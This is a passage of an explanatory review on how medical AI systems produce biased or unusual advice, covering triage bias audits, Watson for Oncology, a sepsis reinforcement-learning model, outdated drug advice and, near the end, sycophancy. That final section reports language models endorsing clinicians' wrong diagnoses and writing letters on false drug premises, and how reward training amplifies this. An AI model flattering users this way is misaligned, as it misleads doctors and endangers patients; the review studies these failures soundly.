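Both results can be true because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and child care, as well as lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Patients who received less care cost less, so the software gave them lower scores, even though it didn't use race as an input.

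The software was trained to predict spending, and it reproduced the difference in spending quite faithfully, with hardly any amplification. The harm came from using its forecasts to decide who needed care.

To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated replacing the healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

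They also trained three new models that differed only in the label. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

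Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other figures changed much less. A developer who looked only at overall performance could reasonably have chosen any of the three labels.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new label could still understate need, because the count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis, and patients who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

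### Changing one detail of a case

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias because they had the software's inputs, its label and the patients' later health. Researchers usually have none of these for a commercial language model, so they use a counterfactual test, which works as follows:

1. Write several versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as the patient's race, and keep every other word the same.
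2. Ask the model for advice on each version.
3. Repeat identical versions to measure how often the advice changes by itself.
4. Compare how often, and in which direction, the advice changes between versions.

Repeating each prompt is essential for distinguishing bias from random variation. In the pain study, one small open model, Ministral 3 14B, gave different pain ratings in 35% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. If its ratings for men and women had also differed in 35% of pairs, that would not have been evidence of bias. The direction of the differences matters too, because differences that favour men as often as women point to unreliability more than bias.

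Even the choice of names can skew a test for bias. When names were the only clue to race and sex, Gemma 3 12B rated White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Young and Matthews had used two names for White men, and almost all of the difference came from one of them, Greg Baker. If they had used only that name, the test would have suggested a bias against White men.

A model could also pass a bias test by ignoring everything that testers add to a case. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by adding facts that should make a child's case more urgent. When they added an active seizure, their own fine-tuned model rated every case as more urgent.

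The main difficulty is that advice should sometimes change with a patient's sex, age or ancestry. Pregnancy is a possible cause of abdominal pain in a young woman but not in a man. Chest pain is more likely to mean a heart attack at 70 than at 20, and sickle cell disease is more common in people with African ancestry. *EQUITRIAGE* left out obstetric cases and did not swap the patient's sex in 22 other sex-specific cases.

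Many cases are less clear. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a study of patients in hospital with a heart attack, in which women under 50 died more than twice as often as men of the same age. It is therefore not obvious that young men and women should get the same urgency score. Aljohani and colleagues treat any effect of race, language, insurance or housing on the score as potential bias unless that factor changes how ill the patient is, but accept that a recent hospital stay or an ambulance crew's advance warning can justify a different score.

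Medical opinion about these differences can also change. Lung-function software long used a lower "normal" for Black patients, so the same reading could count as disease in a White patient and as healthy in a Black one. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel rejected the use of race because Black patients were going undiagnosed. Before then, a tester who took standard practice as the reference would have marked the race-adjusted result as correct. Clinicians therefore need to decide which differences to accept, and on what evidence, before they see the model's answers.

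The test also misses any bias in the parts of the case that stay the same. Switching "man" to "woman" does not change a note that already describes the patient as anxious. The cost-prediction software would have passed a test that changed only the patient's race, because race was not one of its inputs.

### Audits of language models

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published the largest early audit in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models, which included GPT-4o, judged urgency, further tests, treatment and the need for a mental health assessment. The researchers compared the answers with doctors' judgements and with each model's answers to the same cases without a demographic label.

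The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that they recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. The same research group later found this pattern in GPT-5. The models also recommended more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, while often recommending only basic tests or none for patients with low or middle incomes.

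Only part of this resembles past care by humans. A model might learn to recommend extra scans for wealthy patients from a health system in which money buys access. But *EQUITRIAGE* cites a matched comparison in which emergency staff gave African American patients less urgent scores than White patients. The models did the reverse, so copying past care cannot be the whole explanation. Developers also tune models to respond carefully to mentions of race, which may push some answers in the opposite direction.

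Audits from 2026 found that the size of the problem depends heavily on the model and the task. *EQUITRIAGE* tested five models on cases based on about 9,300 real emergency visits in Boston. Each model assigned a score on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Switching the patient's gender and first name changed the score in 9.9% of cases for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, with the other three models in between.

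Nemotron-3-Super changed its scores most often, but its changes went in both directions almost equally, so it was not the most biased against women. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent score to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man, and for Gemini-3-Flash the ratio was 1.34. DeepSeek's scores still matched later hospital admissions about equally well for men and women, so a hospital that checked only calibration by gender would have missed the bias.

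In October 2026, Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open models on 352 children's emergency visits. They added one phrase at a time, such as "uninsured" or "requires interpreter", and instructed the models to ignore such details. Qwen2.5-7B changed its urgency score in 16.0% of tests, and in 5.3% after the researchers fine-tuned it on triage cases. MedGemma-27B-IT, a larger model trained on medical text, changed its score in 41.2% of tests.

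These percentages overstate demographic bias, because the researchers compared scores with each phrase to scores with no phrase. Adding "English" as the patient's language changed 19.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's scores, which is hard to explain as bias. Comparing the two language labels is more informative. The model raised the urgency of 4.8% of cases labelled "English" and 17.1% of those labelled as needing an interpreter. It was therefore more cautious with children whose families did not speak English, which protects them but could delay care for others.

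Fine-tuning made the model more consistent, but not necessarily fair. Nurses assigned the scores in its training cases, and a model can learn any bias in those scores even if none of the added phrases change its output.

The November 2026 pain study had a more encouraging result. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some with more than one setting. They used 50 cases written by a clinician and six of their own, and varied the patient's race and sex by either stating them or implying them through the patient's name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, they could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

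The evidence on opioids is weaker because, from the same cases, the researchers could not rule out a difference of up to 16 percentage points in how often a model offered one. Six comparisons were statistically significant when the researchers corrected for each model's tests separately. In all six, the Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioids, though more opioids are not always better care.

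The choice of model affected the recommendation far more than the patient's identity did. For a White man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. Running the same Gemma model through a different provider at higher numerical precision raised its rate by about 25 percentage points. A hospital therefore needs to test the exact version and settings it will use.

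A good result on pain does not carry over to other tasks. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 705 dental X-rays, found that labels for race or sex changed some recommendations by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude gave Black patients a worse outlook than White patients, and Asian patients a better one. The effects were consistent but small, and the largest was less than 6% of the distance between neighbouring answer categories.

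All of these audits measure how much advice depends on a patient's identity. They do not show that the models amplify bias, which would require comparing the gap in their advice with the same gap in their training data.

### Evidence that AI can narrow gaps

Training a model on a better label can reveal need that doctors have overlooked. Pierson and colleagues (2021) studied why Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. They trained a model to predict the patient's own report of pain from the X-ray, instead of the radiologist's grade. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the grading system had missed, and a model trained to copy the radiologists would have missed them too.

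Obermeyer and colleagues also found that selecting patients by predicted health would have corrected more of the bias than doctors' judgement did. Doctors could overrule the cost-based score when they enrolled patients, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the figure to 26.9%. That last figure comes from a simulation, which does not show whether those patients would have benefited from the programme.

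Hiding a patient's identity can also help. When *EQUITRIAGE* removed the name, age and gender from each case, Gemini-3-Flash's rate of changed scores fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when it was given an identical case again. Its agreement with the human triage scores fell by only a relative 2.3%. Removing these details also eliminated DeepSeek-V3.1's tendency to give women less urgent scores, but restoring the patient's age brought part of it back.

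Age is often medically important, so hiding it could create new errors. Changing the prompt is a less certain remedy. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the *Nature Medicine* audit. In *EQUITRIAGE*, asking models to reason step by step made four of the five models change their scores more often when the patient's gender changed, and reduced agreement with human triage for all five.

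## How unusual treatment habits become recommendations

A system can also give advice that most doctors would not give to a patient of any race or sex. Sometimes the clinician using the system supplies the unusual idea. In other cases, the system learned the personal preferences of a few teachers, relied on treatments that doctors rarely chose, or was trained on text describing care that doctors have since abandoned.

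### One hospital's preferences

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology in about 2014. Doctors entered a cancer patient's details, and the software sorted the possible treatments into recommended (green), worth considering (orange) and not recommended (red). According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation reprinted from the health news outlet STAT, these choices came entirely from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Watson also searched the medical literature, but only for studies to display beside the recommendation. It did not learn from patients' outcomes, so it could not detect when a preferred treatment worked badly.

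STAT's reporters watched the doctors train Watson on bladder cancer, including what to recommend when the cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors had little evidence for removing the bladder or for combining more chemotherapy with radiation, but they still had to give each option a colour. A user who later saw an option marked green could not tell whether the rating was based on a large trial or on those doctors' judgement.

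The studies Watson cited could make weak advice look well supported. A South Korean surgeon said that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose breast cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and cited a study of patients whose cancer had. The study was real rather than hallucinated, but it did not support the advice.

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes presentations from mid-2017 in which IBM's deputy health chief wrote that one or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using hypothetical patients. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Some of Watson's advice departed from national guidelines. For example, it recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe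 bleeding, although the drug carries a warning about fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a system test and not a real patient, and the documents did not mention any harm to patients.

The cancer centre also defended using hypothetical cases, fairly, because old records do not always reflect the newest standards of care. But using them made the advice even more dependent on whoever wrote the answers. Suppose 70% of specialists would choose chemotherapy for a case and 30% would choose surgery. If one randomly chosen specialist trains the system, there is a 30% chance that the minority view becomes the default everywhere. With a majority vote of three specialists the chance is about 22%, and with 15 it is 5%. These figures assume that the specialists choose independently. Colleagues at one hospital tend to share habits, so adding more of them would reduce the chance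 by less. By 2018, IBM said that 230 hospitals used Watson.

### Was the bias an improvement?

Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors openly acknowledged influencing Watson. Andrew Seidman, one of its lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. A doctor who sees a rare cancer once a year may well do better by copying a specialist who sees it every week.

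This argument is most convincing for hospitals with no cancer specialists. Scientific American describes one such hospital in Mongolia, which followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. The advice could easily have been better than what general doctors would have chosen. But nobody had measured whether patients did better, and such a hospital is also the least able to recognise a bad recommendation. The argument also depends on Watson containing the experience of the whole centre, whereas the internal documents described one or two doctors for each cancer.

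Most published research measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from several countries, including these:

| Country | Breast | Lung | Colon | Rectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96.4% | 81.0% | 92.7% |
| Thailand (past cases, 2017) | 70% | 93% | 90% | 94% |
| China | 79.0% | 96.9% | – | – |

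A treatment that is sensible in New York can be unusual or unavailable elsewhere. In an unpublished Danish study, doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. The doctors thought Watson put too much weight on American studies. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* gives other reasons for disagreement, mainly regional guidelines in Thailand and cost in China. In South Korea, national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

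Agreement was also lower in some subgroups than on average. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a study of 250 patients in Shanghai, found 91% agreement overall but only 72% for stage II rectal cancer.

The definition of agreement was generous too. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies and counted a match if the doctors' choice was in either of Watson's top two categories. Watson could therefore put an unusual treatment first and still "agree" with doctors who chose a treatment from its second category. IBM acknowledged in a presentation that the design of its agreement studies made negative findings unlikely.

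Even a strict measure of agreement would not show who was right. If Watson and local doctors disagree about 10% of patients, Watson may be correcting a poor local habit or spreading a poor one from New York. Only the patients' outcomes could show which, and Watson's developers had not collected them.

### Learning from treatments that doctors rarely chose

Reinforcement learning does use outcomes. It learns a series of decisions from a reward that may come only at the end. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, applied it to sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Their system advises on intravenous fluids and on vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. It learned from the records of 13,666 patients at one US hospital, as follows:

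1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour periods. Use 48 variables, such as age and blood pressure, to sort the periods into 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
2. Divide the doses of each drug into five levels, which gives 25 possible combinations.
3. Count how often each combination led from one state to another, or to survival or death.
4. Award 100 points for survival and −100 for death, then work backwards to find the best combination for each state.

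For example, if the best combination in a state leads to survival 80% of the time and death 20% of the time, that state is worth 60 points. One period earlier, a combination that leads to this state half the time and to certain survival the other half is worth 80 points.

In a test on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors had given and recommended vasopressors more often, 30% of the time compared with 17%. The researchers estimated the value of its decisions at 84.5 points and the value of the doctors' decisions at 56.9.

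This kind of learning is prone to favoring rare choices. Suppose doctors gave standard treatment to 995 very sick patients, and 45% died. Another five received almost no treatment, and one died, a death rate of 20%. The rare choice looks much better, but even if both choices carried the same 45% risk of death, there would be about a 26% chance of seeing at most one death among five patients. A system that compares 25 combinations in each of 750 states has many opportunities to find lucky results like this.

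*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes this happening in a similar sepsis model, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the model recommended an approach that doctors had hardly ever tried. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.

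The AI Clinician had some protection because its developers excluded choices that doctors almost never made. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a later reply to critics, reported that doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they chose it 5% of the time or less. With about 14 periods per patient, an average state would contain roughly 260 periods, so 5% would be only about 13.

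Unusual advice can also come from the way a system groups patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The new versions agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, although the patients and the method were the same. A recommendation that changes with the starting point is weak evidence of how the patient's illness should be treated.

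### Why old records are a poor test

Researchers could not safely try the AI Clinician on patients first, so they estimated its value from records of what doctors had done. The usual method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the system's advice. Each patient's weight is:

*w* = ∏ π_system(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_doctors(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the patient's state at step *t*, and *a*ₜ is the treatment the patient received. Each fraction is the probability that the system would choose that treatment divided by the probability that doctors would. The symbol ∏ means that the fractions for all steps are multiplied together.

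If the system always recommends one treatment per state, a patient's weight is zero whenever the doctor's treatment differs from the system's at even one step. Suppose doctors chose the system's treatment 10% of the time at each of five steps. Only about one patient in 100,000 would match at every step, and that patient would have a weight of (1/0.1)⁵, or 100,000, to represent all the others.

In 200,000 records, about two patients would match. If both survived, the system would estimate a survival rate of 100%, and if one died, 50%. These figures use a weighted version of the method, which divides by the total of the weights. The basic version divides by the number of patients and can give impossible answers, such as a 500% survival rate from one surviving match among 20,000 patients.

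*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that the weighted version gives steadier estimates but introduces some bias. Komorowski and colleagues used it for the AI Clinician, but it does not solve the shortage of matching patients. In the similar model that Gottesman and colleagues tested, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Those patients were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

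A policy of never treating anyone scored higher than both the doctors and the learned system on one of the weighted estimates. The only patients whose care matched that policy had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, mostly because they were less ill.

The original AI Clinician paper also reported, as evidence for its system, that patients whose doses came closest to its advice had the lowest death rate. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own system, but also for recommendations of random doses and of no treatment at all. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die. Large gaps between the actual and recommended dose are therefore associated with more deaths, even when the recommendation is useless.

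In a 2019 reply to a critique by Jeter and colleagues, the AI Clinician's developers argued that their system did not share the no-treatment policy's bias towards patients who needed no drugs, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model from only 5,366 patients. Both points are sound, but they do not show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's advice were typical. The reply also gave a simulated death rate of 22.47%, almost identical to the actual 22.5%. That simulation followed the doctors' choices, so it supports the model of ordinary care and not the new advice. The developers described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

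Current research faces the same difficulty. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained systems to choose drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. Although the data covered 44,894 patients with only two decisions each, importance sampling left an effective sample of about 94. Rhee therefore relied on a method that fits a separate model to predict results under the new policy. With one version of the reward, the system appeared to beat doctors by 0.0101 points (*p* = 0.0002).

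The apparent gain came largely from how ill the patients were at the start. Rhee predicted each patient's later disability, on a scale from 0 to 6, from information recorded before treatment. The new reward counted only the difference from that prediction, so a patient with a predicted score of 4 who reached 3 earned (4 − 3)/6, or about 0.17. After a similar correction for early worsening, the system's advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The correction could remove up to about 27% of a real treatment effect, so this result does not rule out a benefit from the advice. But it shows that a reward that measures the wrong thing can produce a very small *p*-value.

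### Checking for dangerous doses

Some of a system's possible mistakes may be obvious even when its overall value is uncertain. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician for four hazards that they and other experts had defined in advance. This test needs no importance weights because it checks what the system recommends without estimating what would happen to the patient.

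| Hazard | When it could occur | How often doctors did it | AI Clinician compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 53.7% | Less often |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 | 2.5% | Less often |
| No fluid | Blood pressure of 55 or less and signs of low fluid volume | 53.8% | No clear difference |
| Maximum fluid dose | Blood pressure of 75 or more and signs of excess fluid | 37.4% | Less often |

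(Blood pressure here is the average pressure in the arteries, in millimetres of mercury.)

Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions out of 984,269. The original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained version recommended 18,929, about 12% fewer than the doctors made.

Some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions were probably deliberate. A doctor may leave low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient, or raise blood pressure after some types of brain bleed. The records did not always contain those reasons, which makes the comparison too favourable to the software. Festor and colleagues also did not test whether patients did better when the hazards were avoided. They mention other hazards that a finished system should cover, such as giving extra fluid to a patient with heart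 failure.

The study also estimated the original system's value at 99.5 points and the retrained version's at 90. Since survival earned 100 points in the original design, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived. It is more likely that the estimate was too optimistic than that the treatment was so effective. The hazard counts are more useful because a doctor can inspect each flagged recommendation and disagree with how the study defined a hazard.

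### Drugs that have left the market

Language models can learn unusual advice from text that was correct when it was written. Challen and colleagues warned in 2019 that learning systems could preserve outdated practice, but gave only a hypothetical example. Researchers have since tested this possibility directly.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which conclusions had changed over time in Cochrane reviews, which are widely trusted summaries of research. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 a new version concluded that they may help slightly. Eight models from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, had to say whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient.

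The models gave the outdated answer to 32–41% of the questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing among the three answers would produce the outdated one about 33% of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old answers better than the new ones, but mostly by small margins, and Llama 3.3 clearly matched the new ones better. In one model's training text, older reviews appeared more often than newer ones because they had been spreading across the web for longer, which supports the proposed cause.

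In June 2026, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested models on drugs that regulators had banned, withdrawn or given their strongest warning. They wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the most plausible answer was one of these drugs. One was rofecoxib, an arthritis drug that left the market in 2004 because of risks to the heart. The study tested five open models alone and then with a checking system:

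1. The model recommends a treatment.
2. A second copy extracts the name of the drug and the disease.
3. A third copy searches the web for bans, withdrawals and safety alerts.
4. If it finds a problem, the first copy tries again without that drug, up to three times.
5. If no safe option remains, the system declines to recommend one.

The table gives the share of questions for which each model chose the flagged drug. A lower share is safer, although the paper calls this measure "accuracy" because its answer key listed the flagged drug as correct.

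| Model | Alone | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.1% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.2% | 31.1% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.5% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.7% | 31.1% |

The study's "hallucination error rate" fell from 90–99% to 36–41%. That rate is higher than the share of answers that chose the flagged drug, so it must also include answers that named another option. The drugs were real and doctors had once prescribed them, so most of these errors are better described as outdated advice than as hallucinations.

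The instructions partly explain the high rates without checks. The prompt told each model to explain why "the correct option" was correct, and no option allowed it to reject all four drugs. A model could identify rofecoxib as withdrawn and still select it as the expected answer. When Osama and colleagues tried a few questions on commercial models with web access, GPT-5.3 found that rofecoxib had been withdrawn but selected it anyway. That is a poor result for a safety check, but it does not show that the model would prescribe the drug to a patient.

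The checks clearly helped, but about three in ten flagged drugs still got through. The study also did not test the checks on questions whose best answer was a safe drug. A system that refused every question would have scored perfectly on safety, so the results do not show how often the checks would block good treatment. That risk matters especially for drugs that carry only a strong warning, because they are still the right choice for some patients. A drug can also be withdrawn in one form but not another. Bromfenac, for example, is no longer available as an oral painkiller but is still used for eye inflammation.

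A hospital could block recommendations for completely withdrawn drugs with a hand-written rule that checks every recommendation against an up-to-date list, without asking a language model to interpret search results. Warnings that depend on the patient require more information, such as the drug's official label. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this approach, in which the model receives a passage from the FDA label for questions about when a drug is unsafe, and a passage from Wikipedia and research abstracts for questions about which diseases it treats.

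### Telling a harmful departure from a useful one

A departure from usual care needs an explanation, and some departures need much stronger evidence than others. Giving bevacizumab to a patient with severe bleeding contradicts a specific warning about a fatal risk. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, reports that trials have not established whether generous or restricted early fluids are better. Giving less fluid in sepsis therefore does not contradict a settled finding.

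Guidelines can help identify unusual treatment practices even when they cannot show whether those practices are justified. An internal IBM presentation suggested basing Watson's advice on standard guidelines and marking where Memorial Sloan Kettering's practice differed. Doctors could then have decided how much weight to give the centre's preference. STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted the idea.

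A system should also report how many similar patients received the treatment it recommends, which may be far fewer than the number in its database. If five of 25 such patients died, the death rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 41%. If the usual death rate is also 20%, the treatment might halve or double it. With 500 deaths among 2,500 patients, the interval narrows to about 18–22%. Gottesman and colleagues recommend keeping a system's advice close to what doctors already do, partly because more patients will then match it. This limits the system to suggesting modest improvements.

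Adding more patients does not correct a biased comparison, as Rhee's stroke results illustrate, so a new treatment also needs evidence from outside the system that proposed it. Agreement from doctors who follow the same guidelines as the system's trainers adds little, as does a second analysis of the same records. A randomised trial adds much more because it assigns treatment by chance rather than by severity of illness. The May 2026 review found that most evidence for using AI to guide fluids in sepsis still came from past records. The AI Clinician's recommendation of less fluid and more vasopressor is therefore worth testing in a trial, but it is not yet a good reason to change a patient's dose.

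## When the system agrees with a clinician's mistake

The mistake can also come from the clinician asking the question. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to go along with what the user says or wants, even when the model can show it to be wrong. A doctor who asks a sycophantic model to check a mistaken diagnosis may get the same diagnosis back, better worded, and take it for a second opinion.

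### Training on human approval

Sycophancy comes partly from the way developers tune models. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe the usual steps:

1. Contractors write answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Raters rank several of the model's answers to the same question.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those rankings.
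4. The language model practises answering, and training favours the answers that the reward model scores highly.

If raters like agreement, the reward model learns to score it highly. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which raters sometimes preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones.

A mild preference among raters can make a model much more likely to endorse a doctor's mistake. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they endorse a wrong diagnosis, and raters prefer the endorsement 60% of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In theory, the last step of training multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(gap/β), where β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a model that endorsed the wrong diagnosis 5% of the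 time would then do so about 75% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how ratings lead to this behaviour, and notes that earlier evidence for the link was mostly observational.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model had validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal.

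In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested a related cause. They rewrote answers from real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models on them. The error rate on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across four tests, the warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher than the originals' on plain questions, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. Training three of the models on cold, concise rewrites caused little or no harm, so the warmth, rather than the retraining itself, was probably responsible. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect, but a hospital that asks for a friendlier assistant should still retest its accuracy.

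### A suggested diagnosis in the question

An early experiment borrowed its hints from the biases that mislead doctors. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, took 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added one sentence that pointed to a wrong answer. They tested six models of the time with seven such sentences, including these:

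| Bias | What the added sentence claimed | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Most colleagues believe the wrong answer | 24.9% |
| Frequency | Doctors most often diagnose the wrong answer | 18.2% |
| Recency | A recent patient with similar symptoms had that diagnosis | 12.9% |
| Confirmation | The model was previously confident in the wrong answer | 8.1% |

GPT-4 did best, answering 72.7% of the unaltered questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 14.0% with the false-consensus sentence and by only 0.2% with the confirmation sentence. Warning the models about the bias helped most of them a little.

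Newer models have the same weakness. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 in March 2026 on 200 dental cases in Turkish, with extended reasoning switched off. Without a hint, the models diagnosed 53.5–65.0% of cases correctly. When the question included a plausible but wrong diagnosis attributed to a radiologist, accuracy fell to 28.5–44.0%. Attributing the wrong diagnosis to a radiologist nearly tripled the odds of sycophancy compared with an anonymous hint. With the radiologist's supposed opinion in the question, the models' ratings of their own confidence were no higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

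Some of this deference is reasonable, because a radiologist's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model is right in 60% of cases and a radiologist in 90%, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the radiologist about 86% of the time. A model that always repeated the radiologist's diagnosis would be right in 90% of these cases, but in none of the cases in an experiment where the radiologist is always wrong. It would also be useless to the radiologist, who needs an independent opinion.

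### Requests that rest on a false premise

Deference to expertise cannot explain the results in *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to write a persuasive letter that treated the brand and generic names of one drug as two different drugs. A model might be asked, for example, to write that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. All five models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, so they had the knowledge to recognise the premise as false.

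GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only for 21. The researchers then changed the instructions:

- **Permission to refuse:** GPT-4 refused 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, but the Llama models hardly changed.
- **Permission plus a reminder to recall how the names are related:** GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and explained the error. Llama 3 70B refused 46 and GPT-4o-mini refused 31. Llama 3 8B refused 33 without giving the correct reason.

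Like Omar and colleagues' warning about fabricated details, permission to refuse helped GPT-4 and GPT-4o use information they already had. The reminder is less practical because someone has to know which fact the model should recall, and a doctor who knew that would not have made the mistake.

Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good refusals. On cancer drugs not in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama 3 8B's from 30% to 99%. Both models also refused many more false requests about writers, singers and places, so they had learned more than a list of drug names.

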